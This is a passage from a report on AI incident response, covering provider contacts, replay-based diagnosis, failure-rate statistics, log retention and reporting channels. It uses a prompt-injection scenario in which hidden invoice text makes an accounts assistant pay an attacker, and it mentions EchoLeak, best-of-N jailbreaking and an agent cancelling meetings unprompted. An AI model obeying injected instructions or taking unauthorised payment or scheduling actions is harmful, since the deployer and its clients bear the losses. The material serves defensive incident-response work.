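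Many of the recommended steps require the responder to have the model's files. CoSAI advises teams to preserve copies of the model's weights as evidence and to keep secure backups of models. OWASP advises checking model files, cleaning training data and retraining. A bank or hospital that rents a hosted model can't do any of these things.

OWASP's example deadlines for a critical incident are 15 minutes to start containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Removing the cause may mean deploying a new, verified model. The accounts firm could meet the 15-minute deadline by switching off its payment tool, but it would depend on the provider for a repaired model. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback and Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 both took far longer than four hours.

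Both guides document the assumption that a team owns its model. Connecting this assumption to the provider's omission is an inference, but it seems the most persuasive one available because it fits where the provider does and does not appear. A team that owns its model has no separate provider to call about a prompt injection, but it does have vendors who supply packages and pre-trained components, and OWASP tells it to contact them.

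Some guidance defines incidents as breaches and covers only attacks on a system's security. Raunak and Cihon took their working definition of an attack on AI from a playbook by the JCDC, a partnership between the US cyber defence agency CISA and industry. A team that used only this definition might never open its incident playbook when a model misreads an invoice.

That could exclude many failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) presents In-Q-Tel's analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The sample ends before ChatGPT's release, though, and depends on what journalists chose to cover, so the share among today's language-model incidents could be very different.

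Other speakers at the May workshop drew the boundary differently. Kumakaw, in *Expect the unexpected*, presented Google's distinction between cybersecurity incidents and "AI incidents", which concern the model's output and logic. McGregor, in a talk on the AI Incident Database, argued that it is a security incident when a hosted model fulfills a request it is supposed to refuse. Under that definition, the security team would be responsible for a jailbreak of a provider's safeguards even if nobody had stolen any data.

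A narrow definition of an incident can't explain what CoSAI and OWASP left out, though it may explain why some organisations never start a response. OWASP counts as an incident any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to unintended, harmful or riskier outcomes. CoSAI's examples include an agent that closes a curtain because a user said a harmless "thanks". Both definitions easily cover the misread invoice.

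**Intermediaries and missing inventories.** A playbook for general use cannot name a particular company, and many deployers would struggle to add the provider's name themselves. CoSAI lists five kinds of party that may be involved in buying an AI system, including foundation model providers, platform providers and application developers. It warns that separate contracts create blind spots and that handoffs fail when nobody oversees the whole system. Participants in the May workshop made a similar complaint about the procurement channel. These obstacles are documented, at least as the experience of people in the industry, but it is an inference that they led playbook writers to omit the provider.

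The cloud platform is often easier to plan around than the model provider. OWASP advises large organisations to agree in advance with their cloud providers on how to isolate a model rapidly or suspend its computing capacity. Its preparation advice for model providers is to have a contact. CoSAI's description of finished AI software lists the customer's responsibility at the model-provider layer as "N/A". That makes sense for building and testing the model, but it could lead customers to think they never need to know whose model is inside the product.

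CoSAI and OWASP both tell deployers to keep an inventory of their AI systems, which can show which providers matter. OWASP suggests recording each AI application's function, purpose, users and data flows. A team that recorded only those details would still not know whom to call when its helpdesk assistant misbehaved. CoSAI's plan comes closer to solving this problem because it has deployers identify their vendors in the same week as their AI systems. CoSAI also warns about staff using unapproved AI tools, and an organisation is unlikely to have contacts for suppliers it doesn't know it has.

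In ordinary software security, a team calls the vendor because the vendor will release a fix, and OWASP's responsibility chart lists patches as the external vendor's first task. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a playbook author might reasonably see no purpose in calling the model provider. This is an inference, since no document cited here gives it as the reason for the omission. The reasoning also overlooks that a vendor can block a particular attack without fixing the underlying weakness of language models. OWASP describes EchoLeak, an attack in which a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft patched the flaw, though the underlying weakness remained, and OWASP reports that no customers were compromised.

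Playbook authors might leave out contacting the provider because it usually ends in an unanswered web form. This is plausible, but it is the least supported explanation. OWASP's contact record, which includes two phone numbers and a backup person, is usable only if a deployer can find a named person at the provider. If many deployers can't, OWASP's advice is unrealistic, but that does not show why other authors omitted the provider.

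Providers may also leave deployers out of their incident plans. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body for developers of advanced AI, describes information sharing among "frontier AI developers, researchers, governments, and civil society". That list omits deployers, although the presentation also names "industry" among the key actors, which could include them. A provider that planned only for the four listed groups would have no obvious way to handle a call from a deployer, such as an accounts department.

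The guides offer little evidence about how well prepared deployers are. OWASP cites McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, in which fewer than 50% of organisations said they were working to mitigate the security risks of generative AI. OWASP does not give the sample size or the wording of the question, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Most importantly for responders, the figure covers efforts to reduce risk and does not show whether organisations have an incident playbook, let alone whether they know how to reach their model provider.

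### Is a general contact list enough?

A security manager might reply that playbooks do not need to name the provider because the organisation already keeps a list of its important suppliers, and an experienced incident commander knows to consult it. One list is also easier to maintain than phone numbers in a dozen playbooks. CoSAI's credential playbook supports this view. It does not name the cloud company, but a team whose Amazon credentials were stolen would probably still think to contact Amazon.

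The reply is strongest for the first few minutes of an incident, when the accounts firm can take its first containment steps on its own and a mandatory call to the provider could delay them. It is also fairly strong for a small organisation that uses one model, bought directly from its maker. Everybody on the team knows which company to call, and the contact list needs only one entry for it.

OWASP's advice comes close to this position. Besides the contact list, it tells deployers to identify escalation paths and decide whom they must notify for each type of incident. A deployer that followed this advice for prompt injection would have to consider whether to notify the provider. OWASP leaves that decision to the deployer, and its steps for responding to an injection do not mention it.

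But a contact list only helps if the team thinks to call. The need is obvious when a pipe bursts or a server fails. After a prompt injection, however, the team may believe that the fault lies in its own software or that the provider can do nothing, and the sample playbook does not correct either belief. This omission matters more when software runs the playbook. CoSAI's samples use a format in which each step specifies the next, so a program following the injection playbook goes from alerting the security team to logging the incident without checking whether anyone else should be notified.

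A contact list also fails when it names the wrong company. An office may have the number of its helpdesk software vendor but not know who made the model the software runs on. The vendor may be the right company to call first, but someone then has to be responsible for asking it to contact the model provider. The provider may keep its records for only a limited time, so a team that doesn't think of the list until it writes its final report a month later may have lost the evidence.

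On balance, the contact list is necessary and is most of the work, but it is incomplete. One instruction in the injection playbook, assigning a named person to decide whether to call the provider, could be enough to fill the gap. It would take little effort to add, and the provider's details would not need to appear in every playbook. Neither guide offers evidence that adding it would shorten an incident or reduce its harm. The reason to add it is that a provider can act on the information, for example by looking for the same attack in other customers' traffic.

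### NIST's two planned workstreams

NIST could change the template that other authors copy. The US government's AI Action Plan gave it the task of working with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards, response frameworks and practices that incident response teams use. NIST organised the May workshop partly to learn about existing playbooks and identify gaps in current guidance.

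At the workshop, Raunak and Cihon announced plans for two workstreams, run by NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One will update cybersecurity incident practices for attacks on AI. The other will recommend how to respond to misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm, "particularly to national security and public safety".

This plan could help with the problem of definitions, because a malfunction would have its own guidance even when no attacker was involved. Its stated scope still leaves some cases unclear. A payment based on a misread invoice would be a malfunction, but a €48,000 loss to one firm hardly threatens national security or public safety. The firm might also need its model provider's help to find out which workstream's guidance applied.

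The main output since May appears to be the workshop report, which NIST announced in November. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does not complete either workstream, and the two-part version of SP 800-61 is still only a possibility.

Separately from the two workstreams, NIST is preparing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a January 2026 discussion of the preliminary draft. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that in May the NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected to release a profile that summer, subject to the agency's approval, along with sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system.

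NIST has yet to address how developers, deployers and users should divide their responsibilities, which is the work most relevant to why playbooks omit the model provider. Until NIST or somebody else settles that division, a deployer that wants its provider in the playbook will have to write that step itself and find out whether the provider will cooperate.

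## How can a deployer tell whether the model caused the failure?

The accounts firm knows that €48,000 went to the wrong account, but not yet whether the model caused the error. The quickest check is to compare the model's structured request with the instruction that reached the bank. If the request contained the right account number and the bank received a different one, the firm's own software changed it, and the model provider can't help. If the request already contained the wrong number, the comparison is enough to show that the model produced it.

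The firm cannot tell from the log entry why the model chose that account or how often it would do so again. To find out, the firm can resend the recorded input many times, changing one part of the system at a time.

### Changing one layer at a time

A replay should contain everything the model received before the bad request: the system prompt, the list of tools, the invoice, any earlier messages and the settings. The firm should disconnect the payment tool first, so that reproducing the failure doesn't pay the attacker again. Its software should return the recorded result of each earlier tool call instead of calling the tool again, because a web page or database may have changed. If an agent took forty steps before it failed, the firm can start the replay just before the last step, then try earlier starting points.

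The unchanged replay is the baseline for the other tests, and each of those should differ from it in one respect only.

| Replay | If the failure continues | If the failure stops |
|---|---|---|
| Same input, same snapshot | The recorded input is enough to produce the failure | There were too few runs, part of the input is missing, or the provider's service has changed |
| Another snapshot of the same model | The weakness is not specific to one version | A difference between the versions contributed |
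| Another company's model | The input misleads more than one model | The original model is more susceptible to this input |
| Same document without the suspicious text | The cause lies elsewhere in the input, or in the model | The failure depended on that text |
| Changed system prompt or tool description | That wording was not decisive | The deployer's wording contributed, and the deployer can fix it |

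The clean document should be the same invoice with only the suspicious line removed. A different invoice would also change the layout, the length and the supplier, any of which could affect the result.

A deployer that recorded only an undated model name may not be able to show that a replay reached the same version. OpenAI's list of supported models includes both dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and undated ones, such as gpt-5.6-sol. Replaying a dated snapshot may also miss a fault in the provider's servers or filters, such as Anthropic's routing error of 2025, if the provider has since fixed it. If the same snapshot fails on one cloud platform but works on another, the servers or the platform's filters are a more likely cause than the model itself.

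The comparison with another company's model is the easiest to misread. If the second model ignores the hidden line, the firm has a reason to consider switching, but the line was still an attack. If both models obey it, the result doesn't clear either provider, because all models are susceptible to prompt injection.

Several layers can also share the cause. Suppose that 12 of 200 replays of the original invoice (6%) send a payment to the wrong account. When the attacker's hidden line is removed from the invoice, none of 200 replays do. With the line restored, one in 200 does if the tool description allows payment only to accounts in the supplier register, and three in 200 do if the original description is kept but the model is a newer snapshot. The provider could use these figures to blame the invoice or the tool description, and the firm could use them to blame the model. Each would be partly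 right, since the wrong payment needed the attacker's text, a model that sometimes obeyed it and a tool that accepted any account number.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, build shared causes into their method. They borrow from fields such as aviation, where investigators reconstruct a chain of causes, and they divide the causes of an agent's failure into three kinds:

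- System factors come from how people built the agent, and include its training, its system prompt and its scaffolding.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, the tools and the information the agent read.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

In the invoice case, weak filtering of incoming documents is a system factor and the hidden line is a contextual one. Treating the line as an instruction from the firm is an error of understanding. With this method, the firm can list the changes that might have prevented the payment and who could make each one. That list is more useful to both companies than a verdict on whether the model caused the failure.

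### Why one replay proves little

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice can lead to a correct payment on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the model fails on an invoice 2% of the time, a single replay has a 98% chance of succeeding, so failing to reproduce the problem once is almost no evidence that the model didn't cause it.

Let p be the chance of failure on each run. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the firm needs this number to be 0.05 or less, which means that it needs

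n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

runs, rounded up. At a failure rate of 10% that is 29 runs, at 2% it is 149, and at 0.2% it is 1,497. The firm does not know p in advance, so it has to decide what is the lowest rate it wants to be able to detect. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 replays. At that point the firm would do better to rely on the recorded output and restrict what the tool can do.

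The same equation gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a fix. If n independent runs produce no failures, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. So 300 runs without a failure mean a rate below about 1%, which may still be too high for an assistant that makes payments.

Comparisons between layers need enough runs too. Suppose the model fails in 2 of 20 replays with the hidden line and in none of 20 without it. Even if the line had no effect, both failures would land in the group with the line about 24% of the time. With 10 failures in 100 replays and none in the other 100, the chance of all 10 landing in that group would be less than one in a thousand.

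All these calculations assume that p stays the same and that one run doesn't affect the next. There are several ways for an ordinary test to break the assumptions:

- The deployer's software may store answers to repeated questions. In that case, 300 runs are really one run.
- The provider may send a series of calls to the same server, as Anthropic did in 2025, so a fault on some servers could appear in every run or in none.
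- The provider may update a filter halfway through the test.
- An engineer may lower the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, to get consistent results. This changes the failure rate that the test was supposed to measure.

Hundreds of replays may also look like an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. A deployer testing variants of a poisoned invoice sends prompts in much the same pattern, so it is probably wise to warn the provider first.

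An adaptive attacker is a bigger problem for the statistics. The 300 clean runs put an upper bound on the failure rate for one invoice, but an attacker whose invoice stops working will rewrite it. The deployer then needs to know how often the attacker's best version works, which testing the old version can't measure. A low average over many attacks may also hide a few that work often. Single attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the reported figure was 2.0%, which suggests that the successes clustered in certain scenarios.

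A deployer can reduce this problem by testing many rewordings, with the hidden text in different places and languages. The 3/n limit then applies to attacks resembling those in the test set, but not to other kinds an attacker might think of.

### The evidence to preserve

Investigators need good records of the incident to replay it. They also need the original raw output because, as CoSAI points out, a model generally won't repeat its output exactly, even with the same input and system prompt. CoSAI advises making forensic copies before containment. This matters because some of its own containment steps, such as resetting an assistant's memory and purging the conversation history, destroy evidence. The firm can disable the payment tool immediately, since doing so doesn't destroy evidence.

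The firm should save:

- the full input, including the system prompt, messages and tool descriptions, and the model's raw output before any software processed it
- the exact snapshot name, and the cloud platform and region that served it
- the settings, such as temperature, random seed, reasoning level and safety filters
- the retrieved documents as original files, because a screenshot of the invoice would lose any white text
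- every tool call in order, with its arguments, result, errors and the identity under which it ran
- timestamps with their time zone, session identifiers and request identifiers
- the version of the firm's own software, with a note of recent changes.

Most of this list matches what Ezell and colleagues recommend. They group the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs should cover each component separately, so that investigators can see whether a filter, the model or the code between them went wrong. The logs should also include the model's written reasoning where it exists, although they caution that this text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. System documentation should include a log of changes for each model version. They also want a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart,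 before, during and after the agent used it.

Newer work puts more weight on how an agent combines its tools. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists four ways in which tool use can cause an incident: the tool malfunctions, the agent picks the wrong tool, it supplies the wrong arguments, or it uses suitable tools in the wrong order. A log that only names the tools would miss the last two. The paper also recommends tracking authentication tokens so that investigators can establish who authorised an action. For most purposes, the firm can record which token the agent used without copying the secret. The paper adds that an agent can faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, authenticated user, so a valid token does not show that the request was safe.

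Whoever runs the tool holds some of the evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that a deployer's logs may better show how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may show more about the tool's own effects. The accounts firm should therefore ask its bank for the payment instruction as the bank received it.

Ezell and colleagues applied their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Using public information, they identified the email and inferred that Copilot's filters had failed to stop the input or the output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as suspicious and followed it anyway. To find out, they would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's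 patch. The case is good evidence that public advisories omit information needed for a diagnosis. Because the researchers had none of the private records, it doesn't show whether the full framework would have produced the right answer.

Software often discards the request identifier that comes with a model's answer, so the deployer has to log it deliberately. The identifier is issued by the company that served the call, which may not be the model's developer. Amazon Bedrock, for example, puts a request identifier in each of its log entries, but Anthropic or OpenAI would probably have no record of that identifier.

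Deployers cannot assume that their platform keeps these records. Amazon Bedrock's logging of inputs and outputs is off by default, and a customer must turn it on in each region (AWS, *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*). This logging doesn't capture calls through bedrock-mantle, one of Bedrock's two endpoints. Inputs above 100 KB, which could include a long document, need a separate storage location.

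Features that store a conversation on the provider's servers can leave similar gaps, because the deployer may have logged only the newest message and a code pointing to the rest. OpenAI keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them, but it discards the files in its code-execution containers when the containers expire. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company deletes its "message threads" within an hour of their last use, so a security team that started looking the next morning would find none left.

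Investigators should be careful with their own AI tools. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI-based forensic software too. If an analyst pastes the poisoned invoice into an assistant and asks for a summary, the assistant may follow the hidden instructions, so it should have no access to email, payments or the original evidence.

### How long does anyone else keep a record?

If the firm's own logs are incomplete, it relies on those kept by the provider or cloud platform. Retention periods for these logs vary with the model, the feature and the company that serves the call, and most have exceptions.

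By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and responses for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. These exceptions give a deployer some basis for asking OpenAI to preserve a record, but they do not oblige OpenAI to agree.

Anthropic's documents are not entirely consistent about how long it keeps conversation content. Its technical documentation says that it does not retain this content by default, except for its most capable models. An older article, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, says that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. It is safest to assume that the content may already be gone the day after an incident. However, if an automated filter flags a conversation as breaking Anthropic's rules, Anthropic may keep the content for up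 to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven. It keeps data submitted with feedback or a bug report for five years, so sending a bug report promptly may be the simplest way to have Anthropic preserve a call, if the deployer accepts it being stored that long.

The exception covers the Fable and Mythos models, which Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic introduced the 30-day requirement with Fable 5 and applies it to all Covered Models on every platform, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as a safety flag, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

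How long Google keeps logs is harder to establish. Google says in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* that it logs paid customers' prompts and responses for a "limited period of time". Willison quoted a Google notice that set the period at 55 days, effective December 2024, but this may no longer apply. For Google Cloud, the consultancy IntuitionLabs gives a maximum of 90 days for abuse logs, which deployers should confirm with Google. In 2025, Google Cloud applied this logging only to customers on its standard terms who did not pay by invoice.

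Cloud platforms differ mainly in who holds the record of a call. AWS's *Data retention* says that Amazon does not share Bedrock customers' content with the companies that made the models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that those companies cannot enter the accounts where Amazon runs their models. But Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the data. Google Cloud similarly has one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. A deployer that buys Claude from Amazon therefore needs to know which service it uses to tell whether Anthropic can look up the call.

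The table shows the position in November 2026, except where it gives a year.

| Route to the model | Default storage of inputs and outputs | Zero-retention option | Can the model's maker see the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days; some features store content until the customer deletes it | Yes, with OpenAI's approval | Yes |
| Anthropic's API, most models | None, or up to 30 days in the older article | Yes, on request | Yes, but it may keep no copy |
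| Anthropic's API, Fable and Mythos models | 30 days | Only with Anthropic's express authorisation | Yes, with restricted staff access |
| Google's Gemini API | A limited period; 55 days in the 2024 notice | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | 24 hours in memory; abuse logs for some customers | Yes, if the customer changes several settings | Yes, since Google is both maker and platform |
| Claude on Google Cloud, managed by Google | Off for most models; up to 30 days for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Default for most models | Apparently not; stored data stays with Google |
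| Claude on AWS or Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | As on Anthropic's API | As on Anthropic's API | Yes |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | None for models such as Opus 4.8; up to 30 days for Fable models | Yes; eligible customers only for Fable models | No |
| OpenAI's hosted models on Amazon Bedrock | Up to 30 days for traffic that a filter flags | Eligible customers, on request | No |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic's policy; 30 days for Fable and Mythos models | Yes, for each Azure subscription, except Fable and Mythos models | Yes, since Anthropic processes the data |
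| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Azure | Confirm with Microsoft | Eligible customers can apply for monitoring without human review | Confirm with Microsoft |

Several of these entries have conditions. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* says the 24-hour memory cache is there to speed up responses, so a customer should not expect to recover evidence from it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, which covers the same service under its new name, says customers must take specific actions in each area to reach zero retention. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for other companies' models, but Anthropic imposed an exception, the 30-day rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse on Azure less accurately without human review.

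Amazon's terms also show how quickly such a table goes out of date. In June 2026, AWS required customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 to let AWS share their data with the model's maker. By November, AWS kept the data itself and had its own staff do any human review. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, some business customers have zero retention for Fable 5 and 5.1 only until 31 December 2026, after which Amazon will keep their traffic for up to 30 days. Deployers should save a dated copy of the terms in force on the day of the incident.

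### Privacy settings and later investigation

A hospital may have good reason to choose zero retention, because referral letters contain patients' diagnoses. But if the assistant leaves an allergy out of a summary, neither the provider nor the hospital can replay the call unless the hospital kept its own copy. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible in such cases. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifier results under zero retention, which could show that a filter reacted but might not show what the model read.

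Deployers can choose different retention settings for different systems. OpenAI lets approved customers set retention for each project, Anthropic's customers can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, and Bedrock has settings for each region and, on one endpoint, for each project. The hospital could keep records for an agent that books appointments and leave its letter-summarising assistant at zero retention. This fits Ezell and colleagues' suggestion to store records for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases.

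The deployer's own log also needs a retention period, which should be longer than someone is likely to take to notice a failure. The accounts firm might discover the wrong payment only when the real supplier complains, after 30 days' credit has expired. By then most of the logs listed in the table would be gone. The firm could encrypt its records, let only a few people read them, delete them after a few months and authorize one person to suspend deletion when an incident begins.

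Privacy settings can also interfere with the replay. A hospital with zero data retention that tries Fable 5 as its comparison model will get an error, because Anthropic and Amazon block such calls. If it changes the setting or uses another company's model, it may send patients' records to a company that will keep them for a month. It should first redact the records or get permission to send them.

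Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping the complete ones for investigators who ask. The deployer should therefore leave the original files untouched, restrict access to them and redact a copy. It should always remove passwords and access keys from the copy, and replace any credentials that the agent may have exposed.

The deployer should replace each name or other personal detail with its own placeholder and use that placeholder throughout. If "Maria Keller" becomes "PERSON_1" everywhere, the provider can still see that the payee also approved the invoice. The redacted copy should keep the timestamps, snapshot name, request identifiers, order of events and exact wording of the attack, including odd characters and invisible text.

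Software can do some of the redaction. AWS, for example, sells a filter that finds personal data in a model's inputs and outputs, using preset types or patterns the customer defines. But a tool that removes every bank account number would also remove the attacker's, which the provider may need to find other victims. A person should check the redacted copy for private details the tool missed and evidence it removed.

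The firm should then replay the redacted invoice before sending it. If the original caused a wrong payment in 6% of runs, 49 runs of the redacted version without a wrong payment would be enough to suspect that the redaction had removed something the failure depended on. The firm can restore one kind of detail at a time until the failure returns, then decide whether the provider needs to see that detail.

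## How does a deployer reach the provider, and what response is it owed?

The accounts firm now has a redacted invoice, its request identifiers and a set of replays in which 6% of runs pay the wrong account. It wants the model provider to find the original calls and check whether other customers received the same invoice. A quick answer is more likely through some channels than others, and whether the provider has to answer at all depends mostly on the firm's contract.

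### The published channels

OpenAI divides incoming reports among several channels, each with its own scope.

| OpenAI channel | What it accepts | What it excludes | Stated response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support chat | API faults, compromised accounts, general help | Personal or sensitive data in the request | None |
| AI phone line (US, Canada, Australia) | General product questions | Reports, escalations, transfer to a person | None |
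| Encrypted security report | Security incidents | Information shared on conditions | None |
| Vulnerability report, through Bugcrowd or by email | Technical flaws in OpenAI's systems | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour | Aims to acknowledge within 3 business days |
| Safety bug bounty | Hijacked agents and some other harmful agent actions | Jailbreaks | None |
| Report Content form | Policy violations, illegal content, safety issues | Account help, which goes to the chat | None |
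| Privacy portal | Privacy issues and data requests | Other matters | None |
| Account team, for customers that have one | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree | Whatever the parties agree |

The support chat is the usual place to start with an API fault. A virtual assistant answers first, and a person may join if it can't resolve the problem. OpenAI's *How can I contact support?* asks customers for request identifiers, timestamps with a time zone and the steps that reproduce the fault, all of which the firm has already collected.

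OpenAI's phone line is a poor choice for an incident contact list. According to OpenAI's *AI phone support*, an AI agent answers the calls, and it cannot file a report, start an escalation or connect the caller to a person. A responder who calls it could wrongly believe that OpenAI has opened a case.

OpenAI asks anyone reporting a security incident to send an encrypted report immediately, and says senders must share the information "unconditionally". A hospital therefore can't require OpenAI to keep the report within one team, and should remove patients' details before sending it.

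Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum suggest that reaching a person can be hard. In *How to reach a human at OpenAI support regarding high latency*, a customer who sent thousands of requests a day to GPT-4o wrote that the share of them taking over 30 seconds had risen from about 2% to 12%. The customer said that half the replies from support seemed to come from a language model, and the others asked for information already given. Another customer, in *Are OpenAI products safe to use for large enterprise project*, could not find any published response times for support. Both posts are unverified and come from people with a grievance, so they are weak evidence of the typical wait.

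The other four companies divide the work in much the same way. The next table lists the routes they had established by 2025. Forms and addresses change, so a deployer should save the current version of each one it might need.

| Company | Technical support | Security flaws | Jailbreaks and other model behaviour | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help-centre chat | Vulnerability programme on HackerOne | User-safety mailbox | Privacy mailbox |
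| Google | Google Cloud support case | Bug Hunters site | Feedback inside the product | Privacy contact form |
| Microsoft | Azure support request | Microsoft Security Response Center | Abuse report to the same centre | Privacy contact form |
| AWS | AWS support case | AWS security team | AWS abuse team | AWS privacy contact |

At the three cloud companies, the response time for technical support depends on the plan the customer pays for. Large customers often also have an account team with a named salesperson or engineer. That person can probably find the right colleague faster than the deployer could through a form, but may not work nights, so the deployer should ask in advance who covers for them.

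Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* add a separate address for formal notices, which count only once Anthropic has received them. The terms also require customers to tell Anthropic promptly if their account has been compromised or is under an attack that may harm the service. This requirement clearly covers a stolen API key, but it is less clear whether it covers an assistant that followed malicious instructions in an invoice while the account itself stayed secure.

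### Where a jailbreak, an injection and a harmful tool call go

Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and their rules are the clearest public statement of which model failures a provider wants to hear about. When OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of prompts and responses. Its reason, TechTarget reported, was that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly. Under a July 2024 copy of the rules, these problems were to be reported through OpenAI's model-behaviour feedback form instead.

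That position has since softened for agents. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. Staff from the two programmes can pass reports to each other.

**Jailbreaks** are outside both programmes. If a member of the public talks a retailer's chatbot into writing malware, the retailer can use the Report Content form or the support chat. OpenAI's vulnerability policy (2025) encourages reports through "dedicated channels" but doesn't name them. OpenAI also runs private bounty campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, but researchers must apply to join.

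**An injection that leaks data** can qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty if the attacker's text "reliably" hijacks a victim's agent into leaking sensitive information or doing something harmful. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The firm's invoice works in 6% of runs, so it would not qualify, although an attacker who sent 100 such invoices could expect about six payments. The threshold makes sense for a bounty because it saves staff from chasing results that nobody can repeat, but it is far too high as a measure of danger to a deployer.

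The firm may also not qualify because an assistant it built on the API might not count as a victim's agent. The rules give OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products" as examples of such agents, and the programme covers risks across OpenAI's own products.

It is least clear where to report **a harmful tool call with no attacker**. If ChatGPT Agent cancelled forty client meetings on its own, the user could report it as a harmful action by an OpenAI product, with evidence of plausible and material harm. If the firm's own assistant did the same through the API, no reporting category clearly fits. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to harm and have a discrete remedy, but there is unlikely to be one for a model that occasionally misreads "duplicate". That leaves the firm with the support chat, where its report may look like an ordinary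 complaint about quality.

Google made a similar distinction in the AI bounty rules it introduced in October 2025. It directs jailbreak reports to product feedback, while reports of an attack that makes a Google product take a "rogue action" on a victim's account can earn a reward. In both companies' programmes, a report does better if it involves an attacker, a victim and a repeatable effect.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, so even a qualifying report sent on Friday evening could go unacknowledged until Wednesday. During an incident, a deployer should also open a support case and contact its account team, using the same case number in every message so that the provider's staff can connect them.

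### When another company stands in between

A deployer that bought the model through a cloud platform should usually contact the platform first, because the platform owes it support and often holds the only record of the request sent to the model. If the model's maker runs the service, as with Claude Platform on AWS, the maker can probably find the request too.

Even when only the platform has the record, the deployer can send the model's maker a copy of the attack. Anthropic's engineers could test whether the hidden line works on Claude, or search for it in the traffic they hold, without the original call. This second report should contain the attack text, the snapshot name and the measured failure rate, but nothing about the firm's customers.

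An organisation that uses purchased software usually has no standing with the model provider. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement, for example, expressly rules out rights for third parties. The organisation should therefore ask the vendor in writing for the request identifiers, confirmation that it has opened a case with the model provider, and the case number. A vendor that won't name its model provider can still forward the evidence to that provider.

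Breach notices travel back along the same chain, and each link adds time. Suppose Anthropic tells a helpdesk vendor about a breach after 48 hours, the most its contract allows, and the vendor's contract allows another 72 hours to tell customers. A hospital using the helpdesk could learn of the breach five days after Anthropic did, even if both companies met their deadlines.

When a deployer uses an open-weight model, nobody is obliged to respond to its reports unless it pays a company to host or support the model. The publisher may accept reports through the page where it released the weights, and a report there could warn other users. If someone else modified the model before the deployer downloaded it, both the modifier and the original publisher should get the report. The deployer can also do much of what a provider would do, such as searching its own logs, adding a filter, returning to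 an earlier version or retraining the model. This requires staff with the right skills, which a small firm may not have.

### Is an injection a "breach" under the contract?

OpenAI and Anthropic make their firmest promises about incidents in their data processing addenda, the contract annexes that govern how a supplier handles a customer's personal data. These promises depend on how each company defines a breach.

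OpenAI's addendum (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" leading to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of the customer's personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. The definition covers only data that OpenAI, or another company acting for it, stored, transmitted or otherwise processed. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lists the same kinds of harm but specifies "a breach of Anthropic's security".

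Suppose the poisoned invoice had contained an instruction for the accounts assistant to email the firm's supplier list to the attacker. The list contains personal data because it includes self-employed people's names and bank details. The model reads the list, writes a request to send the email, and the firm's own mail server sends it.

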